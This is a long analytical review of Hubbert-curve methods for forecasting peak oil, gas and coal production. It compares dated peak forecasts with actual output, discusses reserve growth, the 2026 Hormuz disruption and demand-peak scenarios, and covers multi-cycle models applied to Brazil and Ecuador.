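Jones and Willms plotted P/Q against Q using the oil company BP's figures for 1965 to 2016 and fitted a straight line, which gave r = 0.0703 and K = 1,740 Gb. On this line, P/Q falls by 0.4 percentage points with each further 100 Gb extracted, and the halfway mark of 870 Gb falls in the late 1990s. Despite a correlation of −0.91, the line gives a P/Q of 1.3 percent for 2016, or 18 Gb of production, when the true figures were 2.5 percent and 35 Gb.

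Linearization also yields r and K but no date for the curve, so the forecaster has to make the curve match the data for one chosen year. Jones and Willms avoided this with a second method, much like the one Hubbert applied to discoveries in 1962. They tried different values of the ceiling K, fitted a straight line to ln(K/Q − 1) against time for each, and kept the one with the smallest misfit in cumulative production. That gave the ceiling of 1,923 Gb and the peak in 2001.

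The two methods' estimates differ by about 180 Gb on the same data, and both are far below the roughly 3,100 Gb total of past production and proved reserves in 2016. The linearization implied that only 317 Gb remained to be extracted after that year, or nine years of production at the 2016 rate. Production was somewhat below that rate in the pandemic year of 2020 but above it by 2025. By the end of 2025, the world had extracted about as much oil as the linearization predicted it ever would.

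Enthusiasts could cite a hold-out test in the method's favour. In *M. King Hubbert’s Lower 48 Prediction Revisited* (Resilience, 2006), Jeffrey Brown, an independent petroleum geologist in Texas, and a co-author who used the name Khebab linearized production in the lower 48 states for 1942 to 1970 only and got an ultimate recovery of 196 Gb. Their curve implied production of 78.5 Gb from 1971 to 2004, and actual production was 79.5 Gb. In *A Tale of Four Predictions* (Resilience, 2006), Brown reported that a similar test for Russia, with data to 1984, came within 5 percent.

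These impressive results made Brown confident that the world was about to enter permanent decline. But the lower 48 curve left only about 22 Gb to be produced after 2004. Because of tight oil, the lower 48 have produced roughly 65 Gb since then, nearly three times as much. Brown and Khebab had also chosen two regions that they knew had peaked near the halfway point, as the method requires.

Their forecast of future production did worse. They linearized the combined production of Saudi Arabia, Russia, Norway and Iran, then the four largest exporters, and estimated an ultimate recovery of 570 Gb, of which 55.5 percent had already been produced. They therefore expected the four countries' output to halve by 2028. In 2024 it was still close to its 2004 level, because growth in Russia had made up for decline in Norway.

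### Dated forecasts and their outcomes

Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère revived the debate with *The End of Cheap Oil*, published in *Scientific American* in 1998, when oil cost about $15 a barrel. Both had spent their careers in the oil industry, and they used a commercial database of individual fields as well as fitted curves. They estimated that the industry had produced 800 billion barrels of conventional oil and would recover about 1,000 billion more, and they expected production to start falling before 2010.

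Richard Duncan added up separate forecasts for 42 countries and in 2000 predicted a world peak in 2006. Deffeyes first predicted a peak between 2004 and 2008, then used linearization to estimate that the world had extracted half its oil on 16 December 2005. Steve Mohr and Geoffrey Evans (2008) tested Hubbert's curve against a theoretical model of production and forecast a peak in 2013, or somewhat later if ultimate recovery reached 3,000 Gb. Ibrahim Nashawi and colleagues (2010) fitted a multi-cycle model, which adds several Hubbert curves together, to 47 countries. Brian Gallagher (2011) used a single idealised Hubbert curve and concluded that the peak had just happened.

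The outcomes in the table come from Jones and Willms for yearly and cumulative production, and from EIA's international statistics for crude oil with condensate. One million barrels a day (mb/d) is 0.365 Gb a year.

| Forecast | Method | Ultimate recovery, Gb | Forecast peak | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubbert 1956 | Geologists' total, with a curve fitted to it | 1,250 | About 2000, at 12.5 Gb a year | Production passed 12.5 Gb in 1966 |
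| Campbell and Laherrère 1998 | Field data and fitted curves, conventional oil only | About 1,800 | Before 2010 | Conventional crude levelled off after about 2005; all oil kept rising |
| Duncan 2000 | Sum of 42 national forecasts | Built up by country | 2006 | Crude about 74 mb/d in 2005, 83 mb/d in 2018 |
| Deffeyes 2005 | Linearization | About 2,000 | December 2005 | Crude roughly flat until 2010, then rising |
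| Mohr and Evans 2008 | Theoretical production model | 2,200 | 2013 | Production still rising in 2016 |
| Nashawi and colleagues 2010 | Multi-cycle model, 47 countries, conventional crude | 2,140 | 2014, at 79 mb/d | All crude about 78 mb/d in 2014, 83 mb/d in 2018 |
| Gallagher 2011 | Single Hubbert curve | 2,240 | 2009, at 30.4 Gb a year | 35.2 Gb in 2016 |

None of the dates forecast in the table for a peak in total oil production has held up. Nashawi and colleagues forecast a peak in 2014. Their figure for that year's production was almost exactly right, but production of all crude rose by another 5 mb/d over the next four years. Maggio and Cacciola's two-cycle variant allowed a wider window, 2009 to 2021, which has also passed. Adam Brandt's 2010 review of such models had already concluded that none of them could justify naming a peak year.

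Apart from Hubbert, every forecaster also put the peak within about a dozen years of writing, and Gallagher put it in the past. Modis warned that fitted curves tend to flatten as soon as the data allow, which would explain this pattern. Gallagher's final years of data included the 2009 recession, when production fell because people were buying less oil.

The UK Energy Research Centre, a publicly funded group of British universities, reviewed the evidence in *Global Oil Depletion* (2009). It judged a peak in conventional oil likely before 2030, saw a significant risk of one before 2020, and considered forecasts of a peak after 2030 optimistic at best. It also pointed out that large additions to total recoverable oil would postpone a peak only slightly, as in Hubbert's US curves. With the growth rate from Jones and Willms's second fit, raising the world ceiling from 2,000 to 3,000 Gb delays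 the midpoint by less than seven years.

Jamie Speirs and the centre's lead author, Steve Sorrell, reviewed the curve-fitting methods separately in *Hubbert's Legacy* (2010). They concluded that the methods tend to underestimate ultimate recovery and have wider uncertainty than their users assume. So the centre's warning about conventional oil did not depend on the curves in the table.

### Reserve growth

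Companies report proved reserves cautiously. The Society of Petroleum Engineers' definition requires at least 90 percent confidence that the oil will be recovered, so a field's first figure is usually low. The estimate rises as drilling reveals more of the field and methods improve. This increase, called reserve growth, adds to reserves along with new finds.

Before production began in 1997, for example, the operators of the Hibernia field off Newfoundland told the government that they could recover 563 million barrels in about 20 years. They pumped the billionth barrel in December 2016, and by then they expected the total to reach 1.6 billion by about 2040. The roughly 600 million barrels they still expected to recover exceeded their original estimate for the entire field.

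The same thing has happened to the world figures. Jones and Willms found that reported world reserves grew by about 29 Gb a year from 1980 to 2016, on top of replacing everything the world extracted. The industry and governments must therefore have added roughly two barrels to reported reserves for each one extracted. The ratio of reserves to yearly production, which journalists often present as the number of years until oil runs out, rose by half a year every year.

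Part of that growth is doubtful. Campbell and Laherrère objected that several OPEC members raised their reported reserves by nearly 300 Gb in the late 1980s without large discoveries, when bigger reserves could justify a bigger export quota. BP's figures also include Canadian oil sands and Venezuelan heavy oil, which governments added to the total as extraction became profitable. Campbell and Laherrère also argued that forecasters should credit later growth in a field's reserves to the year of its discovery, so that it doesn't look like newly found oil. That is the right way to date discoveries, but it doesn't correct an estimate of total recoverable oil made before the growth happened.

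Linearization would also make estimates rise over time even if every reserve figure were perfect. Suppose production rises along a straight line from zero, with no ceiling. The ratio of annual to cumulative production (P/Q) still falls every year, because Q grows proportionally faster than P. A line through the latest points always reaches zero at three times the oil extracted so far. A forecaster would therefore get a ceiling of 1,500 Gb when the world had extracted 500 Gb, and 3,000 Gb when it had extracted 1,000 Gb.

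Actual world production has risen almost linearly since 1965. In 2016 the trend added about 0.33 Gb, or 0.9 percent, to annual production, while cumulative production grew by 2.5 percent. P/Q was therefore falling by about 1.5 percent a year, and a line with the slope of those last points reaches zero at about 3,700 Gb. The fit over the whole record gave 1,740 Gb only because P/Q fell steeply in the 1960s and 1970s, when growth had been fast, which made the fitted line steeper. As flatter points accumulate, the fitted ceiling must rise. The correlation of −0.91 does not make the estimate reliable, since P/Q falls as Q rises under almost any history in which growth slows.

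Jones and Willms tried to build reserve growth into the model. They replaced the oil left in the ground with current proved reserves, R, and let reserves grow:

dQ/dt = ρQR

dR/dt = −ρQR + αR(1 − βR)

The first term of the second equation subtracts each year's production from reserves. The second adds new reserves at a rate α that falls as R approaches 1/β, and ρ sets the pace of extraction. If α is zero, the model reduces to Hubbert's. Fitted to 37 years of BP data, it gives an ultimate recovery of 5,484 Gb and a peak in about 2052 at roughly 50 Gb a year. The modelers call these figures rough and the date an upper bound. The model is a more sensible description of how reserves behave, but it assumes the reported reserves are accurate, and its ultimate recovery is about three times the estimate from linearization of the same company's data. The gap between these estimates is a better measure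 of how well the data can determine ultimate recovery than the closeness of any one fit.

### Lynch's and Adelman's criticism

Morris Adelman, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected the idea of a fixed total. He regarded proved reserves as something like a shop's inventory, which companies replenish by investing as they sell. If finding and developing new oil costs more than it will earn, investment stops, and nobody will ever know or care how much remains. On this view, the useful warning sign of scarcity is a rising cost of replacing each barrel, which a forecaster who watches only the volumes extracted will miss.

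Michael Lynch, an energy economist who had worked with Adelman, developed this into a detailed attack on the curve fitters, most fully in a 2003 paper subtitled *Debunking the Hubbert model (and Hubbert modelers)*. His main charge was that they treated ultimate recovery as fixed, when it depends on prices and technology. He also argued that they attributed every fall in production to geology, even where taxes, quotas or a collapse in prices had caused it. He pointed to the forecasters' revisions as well. Campbell raised his estimate of the world's ultimate recovery from around 1,600 Gb in about 1990 to 1,800 Gb by the late 1990s, and he kept moving his expected peak later.

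The record since then supports Lynch and Adelman on the size of the ultimate, but their side's price forecasts were much less reliable. Resilience recounts that Daniel Yergin, the oil historian who chaired the consultancy Cambridge Energy Research Associates, forecast in November 2004 that rising production would bring oil down to $38 a barrel within a year. Oil traded 50 to 100 percent above that. Prices passed $140 in 2008, while crude production barely changed. Yergin's colleague Peter Jackson forecast in 2006 that world production would show no real decline before 2040 to 2050, which has held up so far.

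The economists were right that high prices would increase oil production, though the increase took longer and cost consumers more than they had expected. Tight oil began to add significantly to supply about five years after prices started rising sharply. *The End of Cheap Oil* was a good guide to oil prices over the next decade, and a better one than Yergin's forecasts.

### Did conventional crude peak?

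Campbell and Laherrère's defenders answer that the two men forecast a peak in conventional oil, and that output of conventional crude did stop growing in about 2005. Reports by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises industrialised countries on energy, support the claim about output. *World Energy Outlook 2010* projected that crude output would never regain the 70 mb/d it had reached in 2006. The 2018 edition reported that conventional crude peaked at 69.5 mb/d in 2008 and had since fallen by about 2.5 mb/d.

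By a rough check against EIA data, the plateau is real, at least to 2018. World production of crude and condensate rose by about 9 mb/d between 2005 and 2018. Over the same years, US crude production rose from 5.2 to 11.0 mb/d, almost entirely because of tight oil, and output from Canada's oil sands grew by nearly 2 mb/d. All other production grew by only 1 to 2 mb/d, on a base of 74 mb/d. US production rose by another 2.6 mb/d by 2025.

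The assessment depends on the definition of conventional oil, which has shifted. In 2006 Brown defined it as oil that moves to the well without added heat, which excludes Canadian and Venezuelan bitumen. Tight oil needs fracturing but no added heat, so it is conventional under his definition, and his forecast fails. Excluding tight oil is geologically reasonable, but that exclusion was applied to Brown's forecast only after the fact. Deffeyes expected unconventional oil to slow the decline of total production but not to reverse it.

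The plateau has also not turned into the decline that a Hubbert curve requires. Conventional production of about 25 Gb a year from 1998 to 2017 would have brought Campbell and Laherrère's cumulative total to about 1,300 Gb, or 72 percent of their estimate of ultimate recovery. At that point on a symmetric curve, production is 19 percent below its peak. Actual production was only about 4 percent below its peak, according to the IEA's figures.

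Some of the flatness was also deliberate. From 2017 OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, and its partners, chiefly Russia, repeatedly agreed to hold back production. Their cuts reached nearly 6 mb/d by 2024, and they began to reverse them in 2025. Most of the withheld oil was conventional. The stronger evidence for a physical or financial limit is therefore the period from 2005 to 2008, when conventional output stalled even though prices doubled and exporters had a strong incentive to sell more. Campbell and Laherrère deserve credit for forecasting a turning point at about the right time, but not for the ceiling, and most readers in 1998 took their article as a warning about total oil supply, which kept growing.

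### The supply shock of 2026

World oil supply averaged about 106 mb/d in 2025, the highest yearly figure so far. This is the IEA's broad count, which includes biofuels and liquids from natural gas, so it isn't comparable with the crude figures above. In late February 2026, war broke out between the United States, Israel and Iran and curbed shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. By August the IEA expected supply to fall by 4.3 mb/d over the year, to 102 mb/d (Xinhua, *IEA cuts 2026 oil demand forecast amid Hormuz disruption*, 2026). Gulf producers had shut in more than 10 mb/d that month (Xinhua, *IEA cuts 2026 global oil demand forecast*, 2026).

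Counting 2025 as the peak would be a mistake, because the wells had not run down. World supply rose from 100.1 mb/d in August to 105.4 mb/d in October, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026), and depleted fields do not recover by 5 mb/d in two months. BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026) reported that OPEC and its partners were by then pumping 97 percent of their February volume. The war's cumulative loss, 2.8 Gb by November, is less than four weeks of world supply, and much of that oil is still in the reservoirs and can be produced later.

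All the forecasts in the table can fairly be judged on data to 2025, because their dates all fall before then. A forecast of a peak in 2025 or 2026 should not count as correct merely because the war left 2025 as the record year. That record might last a while even if depletion is not the cause. World production fell after the Iranian revolution of 1979, took more than a decade to return to its 1979 level, and then rose to new highs. A fall in production would support a depletion forecast only if it lasted after tankers could move freely, with prices high and producers free to sell.

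New fits need the same caution, because the 2026 figure lowers P/Q abruptly, and a linearization that includes it will have a steeper line and a lower ceiling. The slow population growth of the 1930s misled Pearl and colleagues in the same way when they refitted their curve in 1940.

### A peak in supply or a peak in demand

The IEA and OPEC now argue about a peak in demand. Hubbert and his successors expected production to fall because the oil would become too hard to extract, whereas the IEA expects that buyers may want less of it, mainly because electric vehicles will replace petrol and diesel ones.

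Blum (2026), in *As attention spans move on from Iran and oil*, reports that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects a peak in oil demand by 2030, but this depends on the scenario. According to Evans (2026), in *IEA*, the stated policies scenario counts measures that governments have firmly developed, including some not yet in force, while the current policies scenario counts only those already in law. Under stated policies, oil demand is just over 101 mb/d in 2035. The 2026 edition adds a case in which governments respond to the Iran war by speeding up electrification, and demand falls to 97 mb/d in 2035 and 85 mb/d in 2050, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*. In the 2025 edition's current policies scenario, demand was still growing in 2050.

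OPEC forecasts no peak in demand. It expects demand to grow from 105.1 mb/d in 2025 to 113.3 mb/d in 2030 (MarineLink, *OPEC Maintains Robust Oil Growth Forecast Over Next Four Years*, 2026) and 124.1 mb/d in 2050 (Novruz, *OPEC*, 2026). The growth comes from developing countries, with road transport, petrochemicals and aviation as the largest sources. OPEC and the IEA are therefore at least 12 mb/d apart for 2035, more than Saudi Arabia produces. OPEC's members depend on oil revenue, which is a reason to discount its optimism, but the IEA's scenarios depend on policies that governments can drop.

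Price is the best way to tell whether a peak in oil production comes from supply or demand. Prices should rise if production falls because extraction is getting harder, since buyers compete for what is left. They should fall if drivers have switched to electric cars, since sellers compete for the remaining customers, and much recoverable oil would stay in the ground. Production data alone cannot distinguish these cases. If demand does peak around 2030, cumulative production will still follow an S-curve, but the ceiling of a logistic fit will reflect consumers' choices and give no information about geology.

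Demand over the next two years is unlikely to show which view of the 2030s is right. In September the IEA expected demand to fall by 2.5 mb/d in 2026, whereas OPEC in October still expected growth of 0.2 mb/d, according to Xinhua's *Global oil demand to see slower growth in 2026* (2026). Both expect a rebound in 2027, of 2.4 and 2.6 mb/d respectively, so growth that year would be consistent with either view.

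## Maggio and Cacciola's two-cycle variant

A single Hubbert curve fits world oil production poorly because production grew fast until the price rises of the 1970s, then fell, and has grown much more slowly since. In *A variant of the Hubbert curve for world oil production forecasts*, Maggio and Cacciola (2009) tried to deal with this by adding two curves together and changing the formula so that each could have a flatter top. They forecast a peak between 2009 and 2021 at 29.3 to 32.1 Gb a year. World production had passed the upper figure by 2015 and kept rising, although the forecast does much better when compared with conventional oil production alone.

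### The formula

Saraiva, whose dissertation applies the model to Brazil, gives yearly production in one cycle as

P = 2Pm / (1 + k cosh[b(t − tm)])

Here t is the year, tm is the year of the peak, and b is the rate at which production grows in its early years, like r in the logistic equation. Pm sets the height of the curve. The new parameter k, which is above 0 and at most 1, sets how flat the top is. Cosh x is the average of e^x and e^(−x). It equals 1 at x = 0 and grows exponentially in both directions, so P is highest in year tm and falls equally on both sides.

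With k = 1 this is the ordinary Hubbert curve. If x = b(t − tm), then 2Pm/(1 + cosh x) equals 4Pm e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x))², which is the yearly production of a logistic with growth rate b and ceiling 4Pm/b. The peak is Pm, which is b/4 times the ceiling, as for any logistic.

With a smaller k the peak rises to 2Pm/(1 + k), and the area under the curve, which is the ultimate recovery of that cycle, becomes

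(4Pm/b) × ln[(1 + √(1 − k²))/k] / √(1 − k²)

The table shows this for three values of k. The first two columns of results keep Pm and b the same and give values relative to the Hubbert curve, which is set to 1. The third keeps b and the total amount of oil the same, and the last assumes b = 0.06.

| k | Peak | Area | Peak for the same total | Years within 10% of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 22 |
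| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.52 | 0.88 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.01 | 0.60 | 48 |

At k = 0.5 the area grows more than the height, so the curve is broader for its height. In practice the forecaster usually fixes the total, and then a smaller k means a lower peak and a longer plateau. (Pm is the actual peak only when k = 1. Anyone who reads it as the peak when k = 0.5 gets a figure 25 percent too low.)

The extra parameter also changes the peak date. Among curves with the same total and identical growth in their early decades, again with b = 0.06, the one with k = 0.5 peaks between four and five years later than the Hubbert curve, and the one with k = 0.1 peaks twenty years later. Early data therefore provide very little information about k, as with the ceiling.

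It seems better to treat k as a shape parameter, which forecasters choose by minimising the misfit to past data, than to give it a physical meaning. Saraiva estimates k this way but also suggests a physical meaning for it. In one common account of the Hubbert curve, production speeds up as companies learn from discoveries where to look for more oil, and slows down as the oil is depleted. The standard formula gives these two effects equal weight, for which there is no geological reason, so k might correct the balance. However, the curve is symmetric for every value of k, and production should rise and fall at different speeds if learning and depletion had different strengths.

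### Two cycles and an assumed total

The second cycle lets the model fit the break in the 1970s. One curve can follow the fast growth up to the oil shocks and the other the slower growth afterwards, and world production is the sum of the two. Other modelers also saw the limits of a single curve. Oil & Gas Journal's *Mathematical model forecasts year conventional oil will peak* lists the two oil crises, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the surplus capacity of the 1990s as events that a single bell curve cannot fit.

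Each cycle has four adjustable numbers (Pm, k, b and tm), so two cycles have eight, compared with three for a single Hubbert curve. Maggio and Cacciola constrained the fit by taking three scenarios for ultimate recovery, from 2,250 to 3,000 Gb of conventional oil, and requiring the areas under the two curves to add up to the chosen total. UKERC, the UK Energy Research Centre, lists this use of ultimate recovery as an outside constraint among the main features of Hubbert's own method. It avoids the main weakness of linearization, which estimates the ceiling from production data that aren't enough to determine it, but the forecast is only as accurate as the assumed total.

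The assumed total almost entirely determines the forecast peak date. By the cumulative figures used earlier, the world had extracted half of 2,250 Gb by about 2007 and half of 3,000 Gb by about 2019. Maggio and Cacciola's earliest and latest peaks, 2009 and 2021, each come about two years after the halfway point. A short delay is expected because the first cycle was largely over by then, so the second reaches its midpoint after somewhat more than half of the combined total has been extracted.

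In a plain Hubbert curve, raising the ceiling on cumulative production by a third raises the peak by a third and, at a growth rate of 6 percent, delays it by about five years. In the two-cycle model, the same increase raises the peak by 10 percent and delays it by twelve years. The two-cycle result is more realistic because world production has grown slowly since the 1980s, which makes additional oil more likely to prolong production than to raise it much.

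Of the totals assumed, 3,000 Gb was a defensible figure for conventional oil in 2009, and 2,250 Gb was almost certainly too low. Oil extracted by 2016 plus proved reserves came to about 3,130 Gb, but that includes Canadian bitumen and Venezuelan extra-heavy oil. Istvan (2013), in *Another Hockey Stick*, puts the recoverable amounts of these at about 175 and 235 Gb. Without them, the total is roughly 2,700 Gb, near the middle of the assumed range. Istvan also cites a US Geological Survey estimate of 565 Gb still to be discovered, which would raise the total to about 3,300 Gb, above the top scenario, even without further reserve growth. However, OPEC may have overstated its reserves, which would lower the total.

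### The forecasts for oil, gas and coal

Maggio and Cacciola forecast the combined output of crude oil and natural gas liquids, which are light products such as propane and butane that processing plants separate from natural gas. In 2018, world output of crude and condensate averaged 83 mb/d, and natural gas liquids added 11 to 12 mb/d. The total for the year was about 34.5 Gb, 7 percent above the highest of the forecast peaks. For 2025, subtracting biofuels and refinery gains (the volume that refining adds) from the IEA's figure of 106 mb/d leaves roughly 100 mb/d, or 36 to 37 Gb for the year.

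*A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* gives 2016 production as 35.2 Gb, the figure used in the previous section. But this matches BP's figure for 2016 consumption, which includes biofuels and refinery gains. Production of crude and natural gas liquids was nearer 34 Gb. The peaks forecast by Gallagher (30.4 Gb) and by Maggio and Cacciola are too low by either measure.

Their 2012 follow-up, *When will oil, natural gas, and coal peak?*, narrowed the forecasts to a single most likely peak for each fuel. For oil, it was 30 Gb in 2015. Production that year was about 33 Gb and did not peak.

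Maggio and Cacciola had assumed conventional oil, however, and the result changes a lot if tight oil and oil sands are excluded. The figures below are rough because each depends on the definition of conventional oil used in the statistics.

| What is counted, 2018 | Gb | Forecast range 29.3–32.1 Gb |
|---|---|---|
| All crude, condensate and natural gas liquids | 34.5 | Above |
| Without US tight oil and Canadian oil sands | 31 | Inside |
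| Also without the growth in US gas liquids since 2008, mostly from shale | 30 | Inside |

For conventional oil, the forecast peak height was about right. The forecast was not very demanding, because production was already about 30 Gb a year when Maggio and Cacciola made it, and none of their three scenarios had it going much higher. But many forecasters at the time expected production to rise much higher or fall steeply, and conventional output did neither. Maggio and Cacciola's flattened curve also fits the plateau since 2005 better than Hubbert's does. The peak date is harder to judge. Conventional crude peaked in 2008 by the IEA's count, but natural gas liquids have grown since, and the total has changed too little for any single year to stand out.

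Their gas forecast did worse. It put the most likely peak at 132 trillion cubic feet a year in 2035, but world production passed that figure in 2018 and was above 140 trillion by 2024. The forecast date can't be judged until 2035. As with oil, shale accounts for the excess. Shale formations in the United States alone now supply about 30 trillion cubic feet a year, and production without them is still below the forecast peak. They expected coal to peak last, around the middle of the century. Patzek and Croft, who also fitted several Hubbert cycles to coal, got a much earlier date.

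### What a fit cannot say about the next cycle

Jean Laherrère, Campbell's co-author in 1998, did most to make multi-cycle models popular. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *World oil supply*, at most four cycles are enough to model almost every country. France needs two similar cycles. The Netherlands has a smooth onshore cycle, an irregular offshore one and the start of a third. In both countries production follows discovery by seven years. The same article models the number of wells drilled in the United States as a basic cycle that peaks in 1970 plus three temporary ones that peak in 1920, 1956 and 1982, and raises the question of whether another will occur. Horizontal drilling in shale later produced another cycle, but its size and date could not have been predicted from the four fitted curves.

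In 1956 Hubbert correctly forecast a third production cycle in Illinois, using a resource estimate by two state survey geologists rather than a fitted curve. A curve fitted to the state's production in 1936 would have given no reason to expect even the second peak. By mid-1955 Illinois had produced 1.8 Gb. The geologists estimated that existing fields held another 0.5 Gb recoverable by ordinary means and 1.0 Gb recoverable by water flooding, and that unexplored deeper rocks might hold 0.5 to 1 Gb more. The total was about 4 Gb, or eight squares on Hubbert's chart. Past production filled three and a half, so he concluded that a third cycle was due and that a fourth was unlikely.

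Hubbert could foresee the third cycle because engineers already knew the technique and geologists had already estimated how much oil it would release. The production record gave him only the 1.8 Gb already produced. Even so, he treated Illinois as a special case. In 1962 he drew a two-cycle curve next to his single-cycle one, but kept the single cycle for the country as a whole.

Tight oil shows how badly this can go when the technique is known but the amount of oil is not. By 2011 companies had been fracturing horizontal wells for several years. That year an expert panel convened by the US Department of Energy, with a chair from Shell, concluded that the country might produce 2 to 3 mb/d of tight oil by 2035, at prices above $100 a barrel and with fewer restrictions on drilling. Istvan, in a 2013 guest post on a climate blog that drew on Maggio and Cacciola's follow-up, used the panel's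 figure to attack a Harvard paper by Leonardo Maugeri, which projected 4.2 mb/d by 2020. Actual output was around 6 mb/d by 2018. Istvan also reckoned from government surveys that all five main US formations held less than 17.7 Gb that anyone could recover at any price, and companies have probably extracted more than that since 2018 alone. (Maugeri was too optimistic about the world as a whole. He expected capacity of more than 110 mb/d by 2020, and total supply was still only 106 mb/d in 2025.)

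Brazil is a cleaner test because Saraiva used Maggio and Cacciola's own formula. He divided production from 1954 to 2012 into three cycles: onshore fields, shallow water and deep water. He set the total for each of the first two at what it had already produced, and for deep water he added remaining reserves at three levels of probability. *Forecasting Fossil Fuel Production Through Curve-Fitting Models* (Kosova, Xhafaj and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fitted curve stayed within about 2.5 percent of past production, but the forecast peak was 2.37 mb/d in 2015, 3.33 mb/d in 2022 or 6.59 mb/d in 2035, depending on the reserves.

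Saraiva left out of the main forecast the pre-salt fields, which lie beneath a thick layer of salt far under the Atlantic seabed, because they had too little production history to fit. He modeled them only as an exercise, with assumed totals. They now produce most of Brazil's oil. Brazil's output reached a record 4.03 mb/d in October 2025, according to Trading Economics' *Crude Oil Production*. Saraiva was right that no one could fit a curve to the pre-salt in 2012. This is the general difficulty with the method, because a new cycle matters most to a forecast before it has produced enough data to fit.

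The number of cycles to use is also a matter of judgment. Albania's production fell from 2.25 million tonnes in 1974 to 0.33 million in 2000, then quadrupled to 1.37 million by 2014 before falling again. Kosova and colleagues, who compiled these figures, describe the country's curve as a single lopsided cycle, though two cycles would also be reasonable. Where a government can choose its output, a cycle may have little to do with how much oil is left. For this reason, a world model by Rehrl and Friedrich, which Saraiva reviews, uses several Hubbert cycles only for countries outside OPEC and has OPEC choose the output that maximises its profits.

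### Sixteen models of Ecuador

Espinoza, Fontalvo and colleagues (2019), in *Future oil extraction in Ecuador using a Hubbert approach*, modeled every combination of four choices: a symmetric or asymmetric curve, one cycle or two, the country as a whole or the sum of 25 blocks of fields, and an ultimate recovery of 7.9 or 10.7 Gb. For the symmetric curve, they credited Maggio and Cacciola's formula but set k to 1 to save a parameter, which makes it an ordinary Hubbert curve.

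Their abstract gives peaks from 2014 to 2025, but the sixteen results run from 2005 to 2025, because several one-cycle models put the peak in 2005 or 2007. Ecuador's highest output up to then had been 203 million barrels in 2014. All eight two-cycle models peak between 2015 and 2017, at the end of the data, and the only model with a future peak was one they considered unrealistic.

Ecuador's producers could not get more oil to the coast until a new pipeline for heavy crude opened in 2003. Output rose from 142 million barrels in 2002 to 192 million in 2004. Espinoza and colleagues set the fitting program to look for a second cycle starting in 2004. For the national symmetric model with the lower total, this cut the typical error from 11.6 to 6.1 percent. But a single-cycle asymmetric curve had an error of only 5.1 percent, and adding a second cycle did not improve it. So the fits could not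 establish whether Ecuador had two cycles or one asymmetric one, even though the pipeline was a known cause of the increase.

In that best-fitting single curve, the extra parameter, which governs how fast production declines, was estimated at 0.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −214,000 to +214,000. There was almost no decline in the data to fit, so the decline in the forecast came from the assumed total. The assumed total also determined the rest of the forecast. In the national models, output falls to 100 million barrels a year by 2025–27 with the lower total and by 2037–40 with the higher one. In the block models with the lower total, output falls to that level even earlier, between 2023 and 2025. Ecuador produced about 170 million barrels in 2024.

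Espinoza and colleagues acknowledged that new technology, policy or prices might produce further cycles "that cannot be identified today". They wrote that they were setting bounds on future production, not predicting it accurately.

### Jumping between cycles

Another weakness of adding cycles is that each old curve continues under the new one. If a change in policy or technology replaces one pattern of production with another, the sum still includes the tail of the old pattern, and the fit blurs the change. Tunnell's *A Cycle-Jumping Method for Multicyclic Hubbert Modeling of Resource Production* (2021) limits the overlap. Each cycle keeps its usual three parameters, but the weights shift from the old curve to the new over a transition of finite width. This fits historical production better than adding cycles does, and it can reproduce lopsided cycles without a special formula.

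Some of the improvement is to be expected from the additional parameters, since each transition needs a year and a width. The model probably describes a place like Ecuador better, because the change there was abrupt. Forecasting with it requires the date of the next transition, which a fit can supply only once the transition has begun. In 2000, a forecaster could have learned roughly when Ecuador's output would jump, and the most it could jump by, from the pipeline's builders but not from thirty years of production figures.

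## Forecasts of peak coal and peak phosphorus

Coal ought to suit Hubbert's method better than oil does, because geologists found nearly all the large coalfields long ago. In 1956 Hubbert projected world coal production from the US Geological Survey's estimate of about 2,500 Gt (gigatonnes, or billions of tonnes) of recoverable coal. Earlier inventories had listed about 6,000 Gt, but the Survey excluded seams that were too thin or too deep to work, which left about 5,000 Gt, and assumed that miners would lose half of that. Hubbert drew a production curve whose area roughly matched the recoverable total. He assumed that production would peak at about 6 Gt a year, three times the rate at the time, which put the peak at about 2150. He noted that a higher peak would come sooner.

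World coal production was 9.1 Gt in 2025, according to the IEA's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026*. That is 50 percent more than the peak Hubbert forecast for 2150. His curve implied growth of less than 0.6 percent a year, but output has grown by about 2.2 percent a year.

His total was probably too high as well. David Rutledge, an electrical engineer at the California Institute of Technology, used coal records from around the world in *Projections for Ultimate Coal Production from Production Histories Through 2012*, and found that the world had mined 334 Gt by the end of 2012. Adding the World Energy Council's figure for reserves gives 1,165 Gt, less than half of Hubbert's total. By the end of 2025 the world had mined roughly 440 Gt. At the 2025 rate, the world would reach half of Hubbert's total in about 2120 and half of the smaller total in about 2041. The errors in his world oil forecast cancelled,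 but these two both made the date too late.

### Patzek and Croft's peak in 2011

At the other extreme, Patzek and Croft (2010), in *A global coal production forecast with multi-Hubbert cycle analysis*, forecast that coal production from the world's existing coalfields would peak around 2011 at 160 exajoules (EJ) a year. They measured production by energy content because a tonne of good coal can hold twice as much energy as a tonne of poor coal. One exajoule is the energy in about 37 million tonnes of bituminous coal, the common hard coal that power stations burn.

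They converted each country's output into energy, using averages from 30 megajoules per kilogram for anthracite to 15 for lignite. They then fitted a multi-cycle model to each country's record, with a main curve for an established group of mines and smaller curves for later expansions. Adding the countries together gave the world total. They ignored reserves, which they considered ill-defined and open to political manipulation. They also avoided linearization, because the fitted line was unstable and often never reached zero.

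They justified the bell shape with the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many independent random numbers follows a bell-shaped distribution. The theorem doesn't support the conclusion, because the shape of the total output of many mines over time depends on when the mines opened. Two waves of openings can give two peaks, however many mines there are.

Patzek and Croft left two large coal regions, Alaska and the Russian Far East, out of their main forecast because the regions had little or no production history. In a variant, they added 125 Gt from these regions, with production there peaking in 2100, and found that this slowed the decline in world production but did not reverse it. They acknowledged that fitted cycles "almost always underpredict" production, but thought it unlikely that new mines could open fast enough to change the trend.

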